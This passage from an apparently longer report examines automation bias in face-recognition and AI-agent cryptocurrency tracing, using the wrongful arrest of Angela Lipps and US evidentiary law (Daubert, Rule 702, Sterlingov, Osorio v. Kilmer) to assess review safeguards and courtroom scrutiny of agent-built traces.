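Howard, Hua, Mueller, Stewart, Pearson and their colleagues tested volunteers whose careers were not at stake. Working investigators might take more care. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that accountability to others reduces automation bias, and *Computer Says No* (2021) notes that people who expect to answer for a decision gather more information before making it.

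Experience alone seems to give little protection against bias. Stewart and Kukucka summarise two experiments on working fingerprint examiners. In the first, from 2006, examiners looked again at prints they had already judged, this time believing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, and changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments. In the second, from 2012, researchers secretly shuffled the ranked lists that a fingerprint database returns. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Other researchers have found that irrelevant case information affects judgments in many forensic fields, including digital forensics. In the one experiment that compared experts with novices, such information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as students.

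Volunteers are also a reasonable stand-in for many of the people who use these tools. A 2023 US government report found that only 5 percent of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar fraud. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* that they ran the photo on a fake ID through Clearview AI, a face recognition service with billions of pictures from the internet. The service returned a possible suspect who resembled Angela Lipps, a grandmother living more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee.

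West Fargo passed the result to Fargo's detectives at their request. Their chief, Dave Zibolski, later admitted that the detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with pictures from the banks' cameras (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). According to the police timeline in Coen's *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (2026), the file went to prosecutors on 2 June, and a judge issued a warrant on 1 July. On 14 July, US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

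She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, partly because of the face match. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, in her own complaint, she says Tennessee was also resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. North Dakota then held her because she could not pay a $100,000 bond. On 12 December, her lawyer told prosecutors about bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The police, prosecutors and judge agreed to dismiss the charges on 23 December. She left jail the next day after 163 days in custody, having lost her home, her car and her dog.

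On 17 March 2026, Zibolski was still defending the "checks and balances" in the process, according to Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). A week later he admitted errors but stressed that a prosecutor and a judge had each reviewed the case and found probable cause.

Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million on 15 September. Her complaint alleges that the detective did not disclose that the match came from a fake ID, or that such matches are only leads. If that is true, the prosecutor and the judge could not have caught the error by reading the file. The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

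The police used a search program, not an agent. They say they also took other investigative steps, but Sottile could not find out what other evidence linked Lipps to the frauds. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, lists her among more than a dozen people whose wrongful arrests it blames on police reliance on face recognition.

### Checks that could have cleared her

| Check | When police could first have made it | What it showed, or would have shown | When somebody made it |
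|---|---|---|---|
| Ask West Fargo which photo it had searched with | Before 2 June 2025 | The photo came from a fake ID | 19 March 2026 |
| Compare Lipps with the camera footage | Before 2 June 2025 | A different build, face and tattoos, according to her complaint | Her lawyers, by September 2026 |
| Send the camera pictures to the state's trained face recognition centre | Before 2 June 2025 | Other possible suspects | March 2026 |
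| Find out where she was during the frauds | Before 1 July 2025 | Bank records placed her in Tennessee | Her lawyer, by 12 December 2025 |
| Interview her | 14 July 2025, if she agreed | She says she had never been to North Dakota | 19 December 2025 |

The bank records came closest to proving Lipps's innocence. But the first check probably took the least work, and six weeks before the arrest it would have removed the main reason for suspecting her. Because a fraudster can put anyone's picture on a fake card, even a correct match would have shown only that somebody had used her photo.

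The last two checks would still have helped after the arrest. Lipps was free within 12 days of the defence producing the bank records. If police had started those checks when she was arrested, the North Dakota charges might have been dropped before the end of July, although Tennessee might have held her longer over the alleged probation violations.

Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski says his department did not know until 5 December that Angela Lipps was in custody. In KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026), he says police could have resolved the matter sooner if the jail had notified them. Lipps's lawyers told Sottile that they had seen a 14 July email telling various North Dakota officers about the arrest.

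Fargo has since banned the use of other police departments' face recognition results, ordered training, and required detectives to report their face recognition identifications to a commander every month. The ban does not address the mistake itself, because the state centre could also have returned Lipps's name if detectives had sent it the photo from the fake ID. A monthly review could also come too late, since only 29 days passed between the referral to prosecutors and the warrant. A rule that every match must appear next to the exact image that produced it, with a note of that image's source, would have addressed the mistake more directly.

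### Judging the evidence before seeing the answer

Sequential unmasking controls what a reviewer learns and when. Stewart and Kukucka recommend a version of it for face recognition. The reviewer never sees information that is irrelevant to her decision. She sees relevant information that could bias her, such as the program's score, only after writing down her own answer. She may then change the answer, but the file keeps both versions.

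For the swap match, a colleague could show the reviewer the 6 bitcoin deposit and ten possible payouts in random order, leaving out the agent's choice and ranking, Marsh's name and any risk score. The reviewer would pick one payout and say how sure she was before seeing which one the agent had chosen.

Reviewers have to be able to answer "none of these" or "cannot tell." When Yu and Knottenbelt's agent matched swaps between bitcoin and ether, the right deposit was missing from its top ten candidates in 28 percent of cases. In those cases, a reviewer who had to choose from the list would have picked someone else's deposit.

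The experiment by Hua and colleagues comes close to testing this procedure, and the results are mixed. The volunteers always answered before they saw the program's verdict, but they still abandoned 138 correct answers. They seemed more likely to keep their first answer when they were sure of it. On pairs where the program was wrong, they switched to its verdict for 33 percent of the answers they had called a guess, but only 6.7 percent of those they had called definite. Since everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether people who see the verdict immediately do worse. The volunteers also couldn't look again before changing their answers, as a reviewer with the records in front of her could.

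Recording a reviewer's first answer is useful even if it doesn't prevent bias, because a defence lawyer can then see which links the reviewer accepted only after seeing the agent's answer. It also gives the agency two independent judgments to combine. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining separate human and machine decisions was more accurate than using either alone.

### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

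In blind verification, a second qualified person repeats the judgment without knowing what the first one decided. The experiment by Howard and colleagues supports hiding the first decision, since a label from another human shifted people's judgments as much as one from a computer. A supervisor who opens a file marked "match confirmed" needs less evidence to accept the match.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60 percent of wrong links. Both would miss 16 percent of them if their mistakes were independent, and 40 percent if they always missed the same ones. The real figure is probably in between, because some links are hard for everyone. Howard and colleagues cite research in which people who matched faces in pairs gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent. Mueller and colleagues also report that people and face recognition programs tend to have trouble with the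 same faces.

Neither study tested blind verification of a trace. The case for it is based on how reviewers behave when they know the earlier answer, and on evidence from other forensic fields.

### Repeating the step from the ledger

A reviewer comparing two faces can rely only on her own judgment, but a reviewer checking a ledger step can often work out the answer again. For example, she can check the link to address B by applying the co-spend rule to the two transactions behind it, using another copy of the ledger. The agent's confidence can have little influence on her, because her result either matches the agent's or doesn't.

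Recomputing a step is the best-supported of the remedies, but most of the evidence concerns programs, such as the one that outperformed both language models in the banking study by Yun and colleagues. That study did not measure how many errors human reviewers catch this way.

Recomputing a finding shows only whether it follows from the records and the rule. The result would be the same even if the second transaction were a PayJoin or the vendor had mislabelled the exchange. Repeating West Fargo's face search would presumably have returned Lipps again, but whoever repeated it would have had to load the photo and might have noticed that it came from an identity card.

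### A required search for innocent explanations

Lipps's lawyer found the bank records within six weeks of her first appearance in a Fargo court. Her lawyers say they have seen no sign that police investigated whether she had been in North Dakota. A rule could require investigators to look for such records before asking for a warrant or a freeze.

For each link, the investigator could name a record that would prove the link wrong, try to get that record, and write down what she found. In the ransom case, she would ask for the other payouts in the nine minutes, the devices that logged in to Marsh's account, and any password reset shortly before the deposit. An instruction to "consider alternatives" would be too easy to satisfy, because she could do it by writing a sentence.

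The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Kaddour and colleagues found that an agent told to look for problems was far more sceptical of a faulty software repair than an agent asked for an ordinary review, but their reviewers were machines. Research on accountability suggests that the investigator should sign the search herself.

Finding an exculpatory fact may not be enough, because reviewers may miss what it implies. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, one candidate could not have committed the robbery because he was in prison at the time, yet people picked him about as often as the candidate from the Coast Guard. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some readers noticed he had been in prison but missed the date. A report should therefore spell out the consequence: "He was in prison on that day and cannot be the robber."

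### Planted errors

An agency can measure what share of mistakes its reviewers catch by inserting some on purpose. Suppose it puts 40 false links into copies of old cases and a reviewer finds 28. Her catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 84 percent. If she also found 7 real errors in those files, the best estimate is that they contained 10 and that 3 remain.

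The calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A wrong digit in an amount is easy to plant but also easy to spot, so the test also needs false citations to real records, plausible but wrong swap matches, and missing branches. The agency should also count how many correct links the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate, and Carragher and Hancock's participants did overrule many correct answers.

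Stewart and Kukucka propose a related idea for face searches. Everyone on an ordinary candidate list is a possible suspect, so no choice is visibly wrong. Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of such a lineup as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". Adding people who had died before the crime would expose a reviewer who picks whoever looks most similar. For the swap match, the agency could add payouts that cannot be the right one, for example because the service made them before the 6 bitcoin arrived. It would have to disguise their times, so this would test only how reviewers compare values and other details. With one real candidate and five impossible ones, a reviewer who chose at random would pick an impossible one five times out of six.

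Planting false links might also keep reviewers alert, since people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare, but neither Stewart and Kukucka nor Mueller and colleagues tested this. The agency must keep the false links out of live case files, where one could end up in a warrant application.

### Reviewing a report written by an agent

None of these experiments measured how much work the remedies would add to an investigation. Mueller's volunteers made more than 300 judgments about pairs of faces in about 22 minutes, but checking a link in a trace takes much longer. If each link takes half an hour, the five main links to Marsh would take a reviewer two and a half hours, and blind verification would double that. Someone also has to prepare the files so that each reviewer sees only what she should, and in a small unit everybody may already know the suspect's name.

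When stolen money is moving, investigators may not have five hours for a full review. They could recompute the ledger steps, check the weakest link and request a short freeze, then complete the review before asking for an arrest warrant or a longer freeze. This would limit the harm to an innocent account holder, but only if somebody has the authority to lift the freeze and a deadline for doing so.

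It is also uncertain how well results from experiments with faces apply to an agent's report. The volunteers saw all the evidence at once and made one decision. A reader of a ten-page report must choose which of many citations to open, and cannot see a line of inquiry that the agent never pursued. Pearson and colleagues point out that AI output often lacks the hesitations and rephrasings that people use to judge how sure a speaker is. A fluent report may therefore be more persuasive than a bare label, or its detail may give a careful reader more chances to notice a mistake.

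An agency could use its own closed cases to test which review procedure is worth the time. It could plant errors in agent-written reports on those cases and give the same reports to investigators randomly assigned to three groups. One group would read the report as usual, another would judge the key links before reading it, and a third would have to search for innocent explanations. The agency would then compare how many false links each group caught, how many good links it rejected and how long it took.

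## What United States courts require

A court may still find a wrong link that a police agency's own reviewers miss. In the United States, the chain to Daniel Marsh would have to meet a different standard at each stage of the case, with the lowest standards first.

| Stage | What the government must show | Who can object at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena for Exchange X's records | The records are relevant to an investigation | Exchange X |
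| Warrant to search, seize or arrest | Probable cause | Nobody on Marsh's side |
| Expert evidence at trial | The opinion is more likely than not reliable | Marsh's lawyers, before the judge |
| Conviction | Guilt beyond a reasonable doubt | Marsh's lawyers, before the jury |

Marsh's lawyers can usually challenge the trace only after prosecutors have charged him. By then he may have spent months in jail or without access to his savings.

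### Names without a warrant

Police can often learn who owns an account at an exchange without asking a judge. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional privacy protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) traces the doctrine's use for bank records to a 1976 Supreme Court decision.

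A federal appeals court extended the third-party doctrine to cryptocurrency in *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020). Federal agents had used tracing software to find a cluster of addresses belonging to a website that sold child abuse material. They then subpoenaed the exchange Coinbase for details of customers who had paid those addresses. The court held that a customer had no protected privacy interest in either the public ledger or Coinbase's records of his transactions.

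The same procedure works even when the cluster is wrong. An investigator with a list like the one the AMLBench agent produced in the ATO case could obtain many names before any judge asked how the agent chose the addresses. Exchange X could object to a subpoena, but it has no stake in whether the trace is right.

### Probable cause and the sworn statement

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches and seizures, and police ordinarily need a warrant supported by probable cause. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government seizes property when it meaningfully interferes with someone's possession of it. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described probable cause for a search as a "fair probability" of finding evidence. The Court has refused to define the standard as a percentage, so there is no set probability that the chain to Marsh must reach.

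The judge normally decides from an affidavit, a sworn statement by an officer, without hearing from the suspect. In the Justice Department filing about a Binance account, the applicant swore to the facts by telephone on 21 June 2024, and the court kept the file sealed. Speed and secrecy make sense for cryptocurrency because an owner who heard about the application could move the money within minutes. But they also prevent an innocent owner from pointing out a mistake until the government has taken the funds.

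Judges have accepted traces as a basis for warrants. In an opinion published in 2022, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui in Washington approved a search of email accounts after finding that the clustering software the application relied on was reliable enough for probable cause. Roman Sterlingov's arrest also followed a trace. An IRS agent swore that the payment for Bitcoin Fog's web address led back through several transfers to a Mt. Gox account in Sterlingov's name. Police arrested him at Los Angeles airport in April 2021, according to L33tz and Baydakova.

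A judge with an urgent application has little time to check each link in such a trace. The National Center for State Courts has issued a bench card, a short reference sheet, to help judges assess the reliability, sufficiency and source of what police give them. The card, *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*, says that automated systems and AI tools call for "heightened scrutiny". For the trace to Marsh, a judge could ask which links the officer had checked in the ledger, who supplied the label for address D, and whether anyone had looked for another payout that fitted.

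A defendant can challenge the affidavit later, but the standard is demanding. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the defendant must show that the officer included a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the warrant would have lacked probable cause without it. Many courts apply the same test to omissions. The challenge would usually fail if the officer honestly believed an agent's false label, so this remedy works better against concealment than against automation bias.

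### *Osorio v. Kilmer* and the match that stood alone

In early November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a suit over an AI-based arrest proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check after face recognition software matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He then sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

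Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. He also refused, at this stage of the case, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he came to suspect Osorio.

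The judge ruled on the pleadings, in which each side first sets out its case. At that stage he had to treat Osorio's factual claims as true, so the ruling does not establish that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other courts may follow the decision but do not have to, because it comes from a single trial judge.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for 10 hours. She sued, and Judge Judith Levy called the events "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her claim against the officer who prepared the warrant (Insurance Journal, 2025). Besides a facial recognition match, the police had the victim's identification of Woodruff from a photo lineup.

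That second piece of evidence was less independent than it looked. A face recognition program searches for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness may well pick the program's candidate from a lineup even if that person is innocent. The equivalent in the ransom case would be a second database that had copied its tag from the first. If courts accept such agreement as corroboration, the principle in *Osorio* will prevent few wrongful arrests.

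Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that Ohio judge Richard McMonagle excluded evidence against Qeyeon Tolbert, a murder suspect, because police had used a Clearview match to get a search warrant. McMonagle said that such a match, like an anonymous tip, cannot establish probable cause alone. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert brief* (2026), a filing by the US association of criminal defence lawyers, shows that the case was before an appeals court in April 2026.

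Unlike a face match, a trace comes with records that a judge can read. An officer could cite the ledger entries to corroborate the movement of money, but not the swap match or the claim that Marsh used the account. An affidavit that says only "our AI agent identified Daniel Marsh" resembles the allegations in *Osorio*. Adding Exchange X's login and payment records would provide separate evidence about who used the account.

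### AI steps that never reach the judge

A judge can question an AI step only if the officer mentions it. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes police reports that credit an identification to a review of footage and "subsequent investigation" when software had supplied the name. The defence then sees the evidence that police found afterwards, but not how they came to suspect the defendant. The equivalent in a tracing case would be writing that "investigators identified an account at Exchange X" without mentioning the AI agent, its query limit or the branches it did not follow.

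Officers who disclose that they used an AI tool may lose the case as a result. In November 2026, an Arizona judge found no probable cause and released a man suspected of drunk driving after learning that the arresting officer had used AI to write the report (Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). Officers who hear of this may disclose less. *Osorio* gives them the opposite incentive, because an incomplete account of the identification helped keep Kilmer in the suit.

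Judges could reduce the temptation to hide AI use by treating disclosure as a reason to examine the records, without assuming that AI makes a report worthless. If the officer attached the ledger entries and the log of what she checked herself, the judge could assess those as well as her choice of software.

### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

At trial, the judge first decides admissibility, which is whether the jury may hear the evidence at all. The jury then decides how much weight to give it. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. An expert must be qualified, and the side calling her must satisfy the judge on four points:

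- Her specialised knowledge will help the jury.
- She has sufficient facts or data.
- Her testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- Her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An amendment that took effect in December 2023 made explicit that each point must be more likely than not. Some judges had been admitting opinions with weak foundations and leaving the jury to discount them. The amendment also changed the last point to cover the opinion itself. An expert who used a sound clustering method could still fail that test if she concluded from the cluster that Marsh personally moved the money.

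In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court set out factors for judging whether scientific expert testimony is reliable. A judge may consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has undergone peer review, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. The test is flexible, and a method need not satisfy every factor. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to assess reliability to all expert testimony, including technical testimony.

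Judges can also admit an expert but restrict what she says. In *US v. Graham* (2024), the defence challenged toolmark analysis, which links marks on bullets and cartridge cases to a particular gun. The court admitted the examiner's opinion but, citing the recent amendment, ordered her to follow Justice Department limits on how examiners state their conclusions. A judge could likewise allow a tracing expert to say that two addresses funded one transaction, but not that "the suspect's wallet" paid the swap service.

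State courts have their own rules, and in several states the main test is whether experts generally accept a method. A Washington state judge applied that test in *State v. Puloka* (2024) and excluded a video that the defence had sharpened with AI. A defendant who wants to use an agent's trace to show that the money went elsewhere could face the same obstacle.

### The challenge to Reactor in *United States v. Sterlingov*

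The leading US ruling on tracing software came shortly before Sterlingov's trial for running the mixer Bitcoin Fog. Two government experts, Luke Scholl of the FBI and Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis, had relied on Reactor, Chainalysis's main tracing program. Judge Randolph Moss heard testimony on the experts in June, July and August 2023 and explained his decision in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) on 29 February.

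The defence called Reactor "junk science" with no peer review and no known error rate. Its expert was Jonelle Still of CipherTrace, a tracing company owned by Mastercard. According to Fortune (2024), she wrote a 41-page report that described Chainalysis's attributions as "unverifiable" and the investigation as "massively incomplete", and pointed out that no standards body oversees the industry. She worked for a competitor of Chainalysis, so she had relevant experience but also a possible commercial interest.

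Moss accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that some of the heuristics had not undergone peer review and that Chainalysis did not collect an error rate in one place. He admitted the evidence anyway because he found substantial support for the view that the software was highly reliable and, "if anything, conservative" in grouping addresses. He expressly applied the "more likely than not" standard and left the defence free to challenge Reactor's accuracy before the jury.

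He also relied on the fact that people can check much of the software's work without it. He wrote that someone could confirm or challenge a particular cluster with the public ledger, "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work". This kind of check works for the co-spend heuristic, but not for behavioural rules that the vendor keeps private.

*Ghost Clusters*, published a year after the ruling, partly supports calling the tool "conservative". But its results for BestMixer show that the addresses a conservative tool misses can still make a trace wrong.

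Moss's opinion does not require other judges to admit Reactor, let alone another company's product. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test* says analytics can often lead to a real user, particularly when investigators combine them with other information. A prosecutor who offers only a cluster and a label would therefore have a weaker case than the technology's general reputation suggests.

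### What Sterlingov was not allowed to read

Accounting Today's *Wall Street-backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial* reports that Chainalysis resisted the defence's requests for its source code and for testimony from its executives, and asked Moss to hold the defence team in contempt for what it called harassment. When the defence proposed Bryan Bishop as a source-code expert, Chainalysis (2023) responded with a filing that included a draft protective order, which would restrict who could see the code and how.

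The defence received a fuller account of the behavioural rules in September 2023, but Moss allowed only Sterlingov's lawyers to read it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions*. The restriction keeps the rules from criminals, but it also keeps them from Sterlingov, who knows his own transactions best. If a rule had wrongly linked one of his payments to the mixer, he might have recognised the mistake faster than any expert. His lawyers could still ask him about individual transactions, but they would have to guess which ones.

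A jury convicted Sterlingov in 2024, and the judge sentenced him to 12 and a half years in prison. He admitted using Bitcoin Fog for privacy, which is legal, but denied running it, according to TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows* (2024), a critical essay on the case from a Bitcoin news site. Clustering can't easily distinguish an operator from a regular customer, since both will have many transactions connected with the service.

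*Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence* (Keely, 2025) reports that the Bitcoin Fog operator argued on appeal that prosecutors had failed to tie him to a crime in Washington and had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence. The appeals court heard the case on 12 May 2026, and the discussion mainly concerned venue, which is whether the government could try him in Washington (Index.vn, *Bitcoin Fog appeal tests DOJ theory*). The judges seemed unsure how to decide, according to *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial* (Dreid, 2026). A decision on venue alone would give lower courts no guidance on whether Reactor is reliable.

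### The precedent of DNA software

Courts have already dealt with proprietary forensic programs in DNA cases. When several people have touched an object, a laboratory may find a mixture of their DNA that an analyst cannot separate by eye. Probabilistic genotyping software calculates a likelihood ratio for the claim that a suspect contributed to the mixture.

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), police in Michigan found a pistol with the DNA of three people on it. The program STRmix estimated that the smallest contributor supplied 7 percent of the DNA, and gave a ratio of 49 million to one in favour of Daniel Gissantaner being among the three. The trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling. It noted that more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed STRmix, that dozens of US laboratories used it, and that in one large study it had correctly excluded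 about 99 percent of people who had not contributed to a mixture.

In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal judge in Pennsylvania admitted results from TrueAllele, a competing program. The two cases favour tracing vendors on one point, that a program can be admissible even if a private company owns it and its developers did much of the testing.

TFTC argues that blockchain analysis is the latest form of "black-box" forensics, in which a defendant cannot examine the result against him. The comparison overlooks that Reactor is harder to test than DNA analysis, while its co-spend links are easier to examine. A DNA laboratory can mix samples from known people and run thousands of tests with known answers, but a tracing company has to wait for police to seize a server before it can check its results. However, anyone can read the public ledger behind a co-spend link, whereas a defence expert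 needs the laboratory's data to examine a DNA mixture.

The 99 percent figure for STRmix implies a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, which would be too high for searching a large database. The risk was lower for Gissantaner because most false inclusions in the study had likelihood ratios far below the 49 million in his case. If an agent gives no comparable measure for each link in its chain, a court cannot distinguish the risk of error in a particular case from the overall error rate.

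### Machine output without an expert

Prosecutors might offer the agent's report without calling an expert to defend it. They would still have to meet Federal Rule of Evidence 901, which requires evidence that an item is what the party offering it claims. For machine output, Rule 901(b)(9) accepts evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". The judge only has to find that a reasonable jury could accept the claim, which is easier to satisfy than Rule 702's test for expert testimony.

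If a human expert testified that the ransom reached address D, the judge would examine her method under Rule 702. But that stricter rule might not apply if an officer submitted a printout with the same conclusion, because no witness would be giving an expert opinion.

Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, was meant to apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers "without an expert witness" but that would be subject to them if a witness gave it. The judge could admit such evidence only if it was helpful, rested on sufficient data, and came from reliable methods reliably applied. Output from simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers, was exempt.

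Supporters of the proposed rule argued that a party should not be able to avoid a reliability test by not calling an expert to testify. A jury may give a fluent report more weight than it deserves, and the other side cannot cross-examine a program. The rule would have required prosecutors who offered an agent's trace to prove that the system worked reliably in this case, including at the swap.

Some critics thought the rule unnecessary because judges can already refuse expert conclusions from ordinary witnesses under Rule 701, and can exclude evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The Justice Department opposed the proposal even before it was published. Other critics feared that a separate path for machine evidence would encourage parties to do without experts. They also found "machine-generated" too broad, because it might cover much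 ordinary software whose reliability nobody disputes.

In 2026 the rulemakers decided not to advance the proposal. A careful judge can reach the same result with the existing rules, as the critics say, but Marsh would be protected only if his lawyer objected on the right ground and the judge recognised the printout as an expert opinion. Both are less likely when the output looks like a routine business record.

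### Cybercheck, or what code and logs are good for

Cybercheck shows what can happen when the defence has neither a program's code nor a record of what it did. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold Cybercheck to US police as an automated search of publicly available online information. Its reports purportedly placed a suspect's device or online profile near a crime at a particular time. Prosecutors used these reports in murder cases, and the company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified to explain them.

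The reports stated conclusions without the raw data behind them. When a report placed a device near a certain wireless network, a defence expert had no saved record to check. Defence lawyers demanded the source code and supporting material, and prosecutors withdrew the reports in some cases.

A withdrawal protects the defendant whose lawyer asked, but usually means the court never rules on whether the product works. Another defendant may already have pleaded guilty after seeing a similar report. Police can also keep using a product for leads after prosecutors have stopped presenting its reports to juries, and the defence may never learn of it.

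Access to code can expose errors that no user would notice. In 2016, a federal judge ordered disclosure of the source code for FST, a DNA program developed by New York City's laboratory. A defence expert found a function that dropped some data from the calculation. The laboratory had not described this function in its published validation. An examiner could not have explained that choice from the log of an individual case, because the program would have recorded only the final numbers.

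For an agent, the log and saved query results matter more to the defence than the source code. The harness code can reveal a query limit or a rule for closing leads, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings that nobody can read like a program. If Cybercheck had kept and disclosed the page or signal behind each claim, a judge could have tested individual findings without resolving the dispute over its source code.

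### What counts as an agent's method

Rule 702 is written for experts whose methods others can examine. In *Sterlingov*, the disputed method was a set of clustering rules. An agent uses such rules but also chooses its own steps.

A prosecutor would probably define the method narrowly, as the rule behind each reported link, so the court would need to assess only rules such as the co-spend heuristic and the swap match. A defence lawyer would also include the model, the harness, the instructions, the databases and the query limit, because all of them affect whom the agent names.

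What counts as the expert's method depends on what the prosecution wants the jury to believe. If an expert says only that addresses A and F funded the same transaction, how the agent found it does not matter. If she says that E received the best-matching payout, she is also claiming that the other payouts matched less well. The search is then part of the method, and the prosecution should have to show that it was reliable.

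| *Daubert* factor | STRmix in *Gissantaner* | Reactor in *Sterlingov* | A chain that an agent built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mixtures from known people | Evidence of reliability, but no central record of errors | Tests on famous thefts, with the starting point already correct |
| Peer review | More than 50 articles | Some heuristics only | A few recent papers, mostly on research systems |
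| Error rate | About 1 percent false inclusions in one study | No single figure | Varies by harness, case and run; unknown for naming a person |
| Standards | Published laboratory guidelines | No standards body, according to the defence expert | Vendors' own guidance |
| Acceptance | Dozens of US laboratories | Wide use by investigators | Commercial agents on sale only since March 2026 |

On these factors, the case for admitting an agent's complete search is weaker than the case for admitting either program. The best benchmark results would help a prosecutor only if police had used the same model and harness that the benchmark tested. Even then, the results would not satisfy Rule 702's last requirement, because they measure average performance and the requirement concerns the specific run used in the case.

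In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a trust dispute in a New York court, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of damages but could not remember what he had typed or explain which sources the program used. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different amounts. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that the court should hold a hearing on its reliability.

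The variation in *Weber* was small, and anyone could have redone the arithmetic. Repeated runs of a trace can differ in more important ways. If four of five runs did not reach Marsh, those four would probably count as evidence favourable to him. *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose such evidence when it could affect the outcome.

Courts do not demand an error rate for a detective's judgment, even though detectives also choose their own steps. But a detective can explain on the stand why she abandoned a lead. If a lawyer asks the agent the same question months later, the model will generate a new answer, which may have little to do with what happened during the run.

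Prosecutors are safest using the agent to find leads and having a human expert establish each link again from the records. The expert can then testify about a method she applied herself, much as Moss imagined someone checking Reactor with a pencil. This works well for checking the links in the report, but it won't reveal what the agent left out unless she also repeats the search.

### Who can answer for the chain

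Cross-examination requires a witness who knows the answers. The evidentiary chain to Marsh draws on several people's work, and no single witness can defend all of it.

| Possible witness | What the witness can explain | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator who ran the agent | Her instructions, the number of runs and the links she checked | Why the model closed a branch |
| Engineer from the agent's vendor | How the harness works and how the company tested it | Whether the label for D is true |
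| Analyst who created the label | Where the label came from and when | Whether D still belonged to X on the day of the deposit |
| Records officer at Exchange X | Whose name is on the account and which devices logged in | Who was holding the device |

The rule against hearsay limits prosecutors' ability to call only the investigator and have her repeat what others recorded. It generally bars a witness from relaying someone else's out-of-court statement to prove that the statement is true. Only people can make statements under the rule, so courts usually don't treat purely automatic output as hearsay.

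In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker with coordinates on a Google Earth satellite image was not hearsay because the program had placed and labelled it automatically. The marker would have been hearsay if a person had placed it and typed the label. By that reasoning, a list of addresses that a program grouped under the co-spend rule is probably not hearsay, but the label "Exchange X deposit address" may be if an analyst typed it. Prosecutors might still get the label admitted as a business record if the company made it in the ordinary course of its work and the source looks trustworthy.

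Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a drug expert based his opinion on the notes of an analyst who did not testify. The Supreme Court held that if an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support his opinion, and they support it only if true, he is offering them for their truth. The right then applies if the statements are testimonial, which broadly means someone made them mainly to serve as evidence in a prosecution.

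A tag a vendor created years ago to help banks screen payments is probably not testimonial, but one its analyst created last month, after police asked who owned address D, is much closer to the notes in *Smith*. The agent's report may mix the two without distinguishing them, so Marsh's lawyer needs the date and author of every tag before she can decide whom to call.

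## What English and European law require

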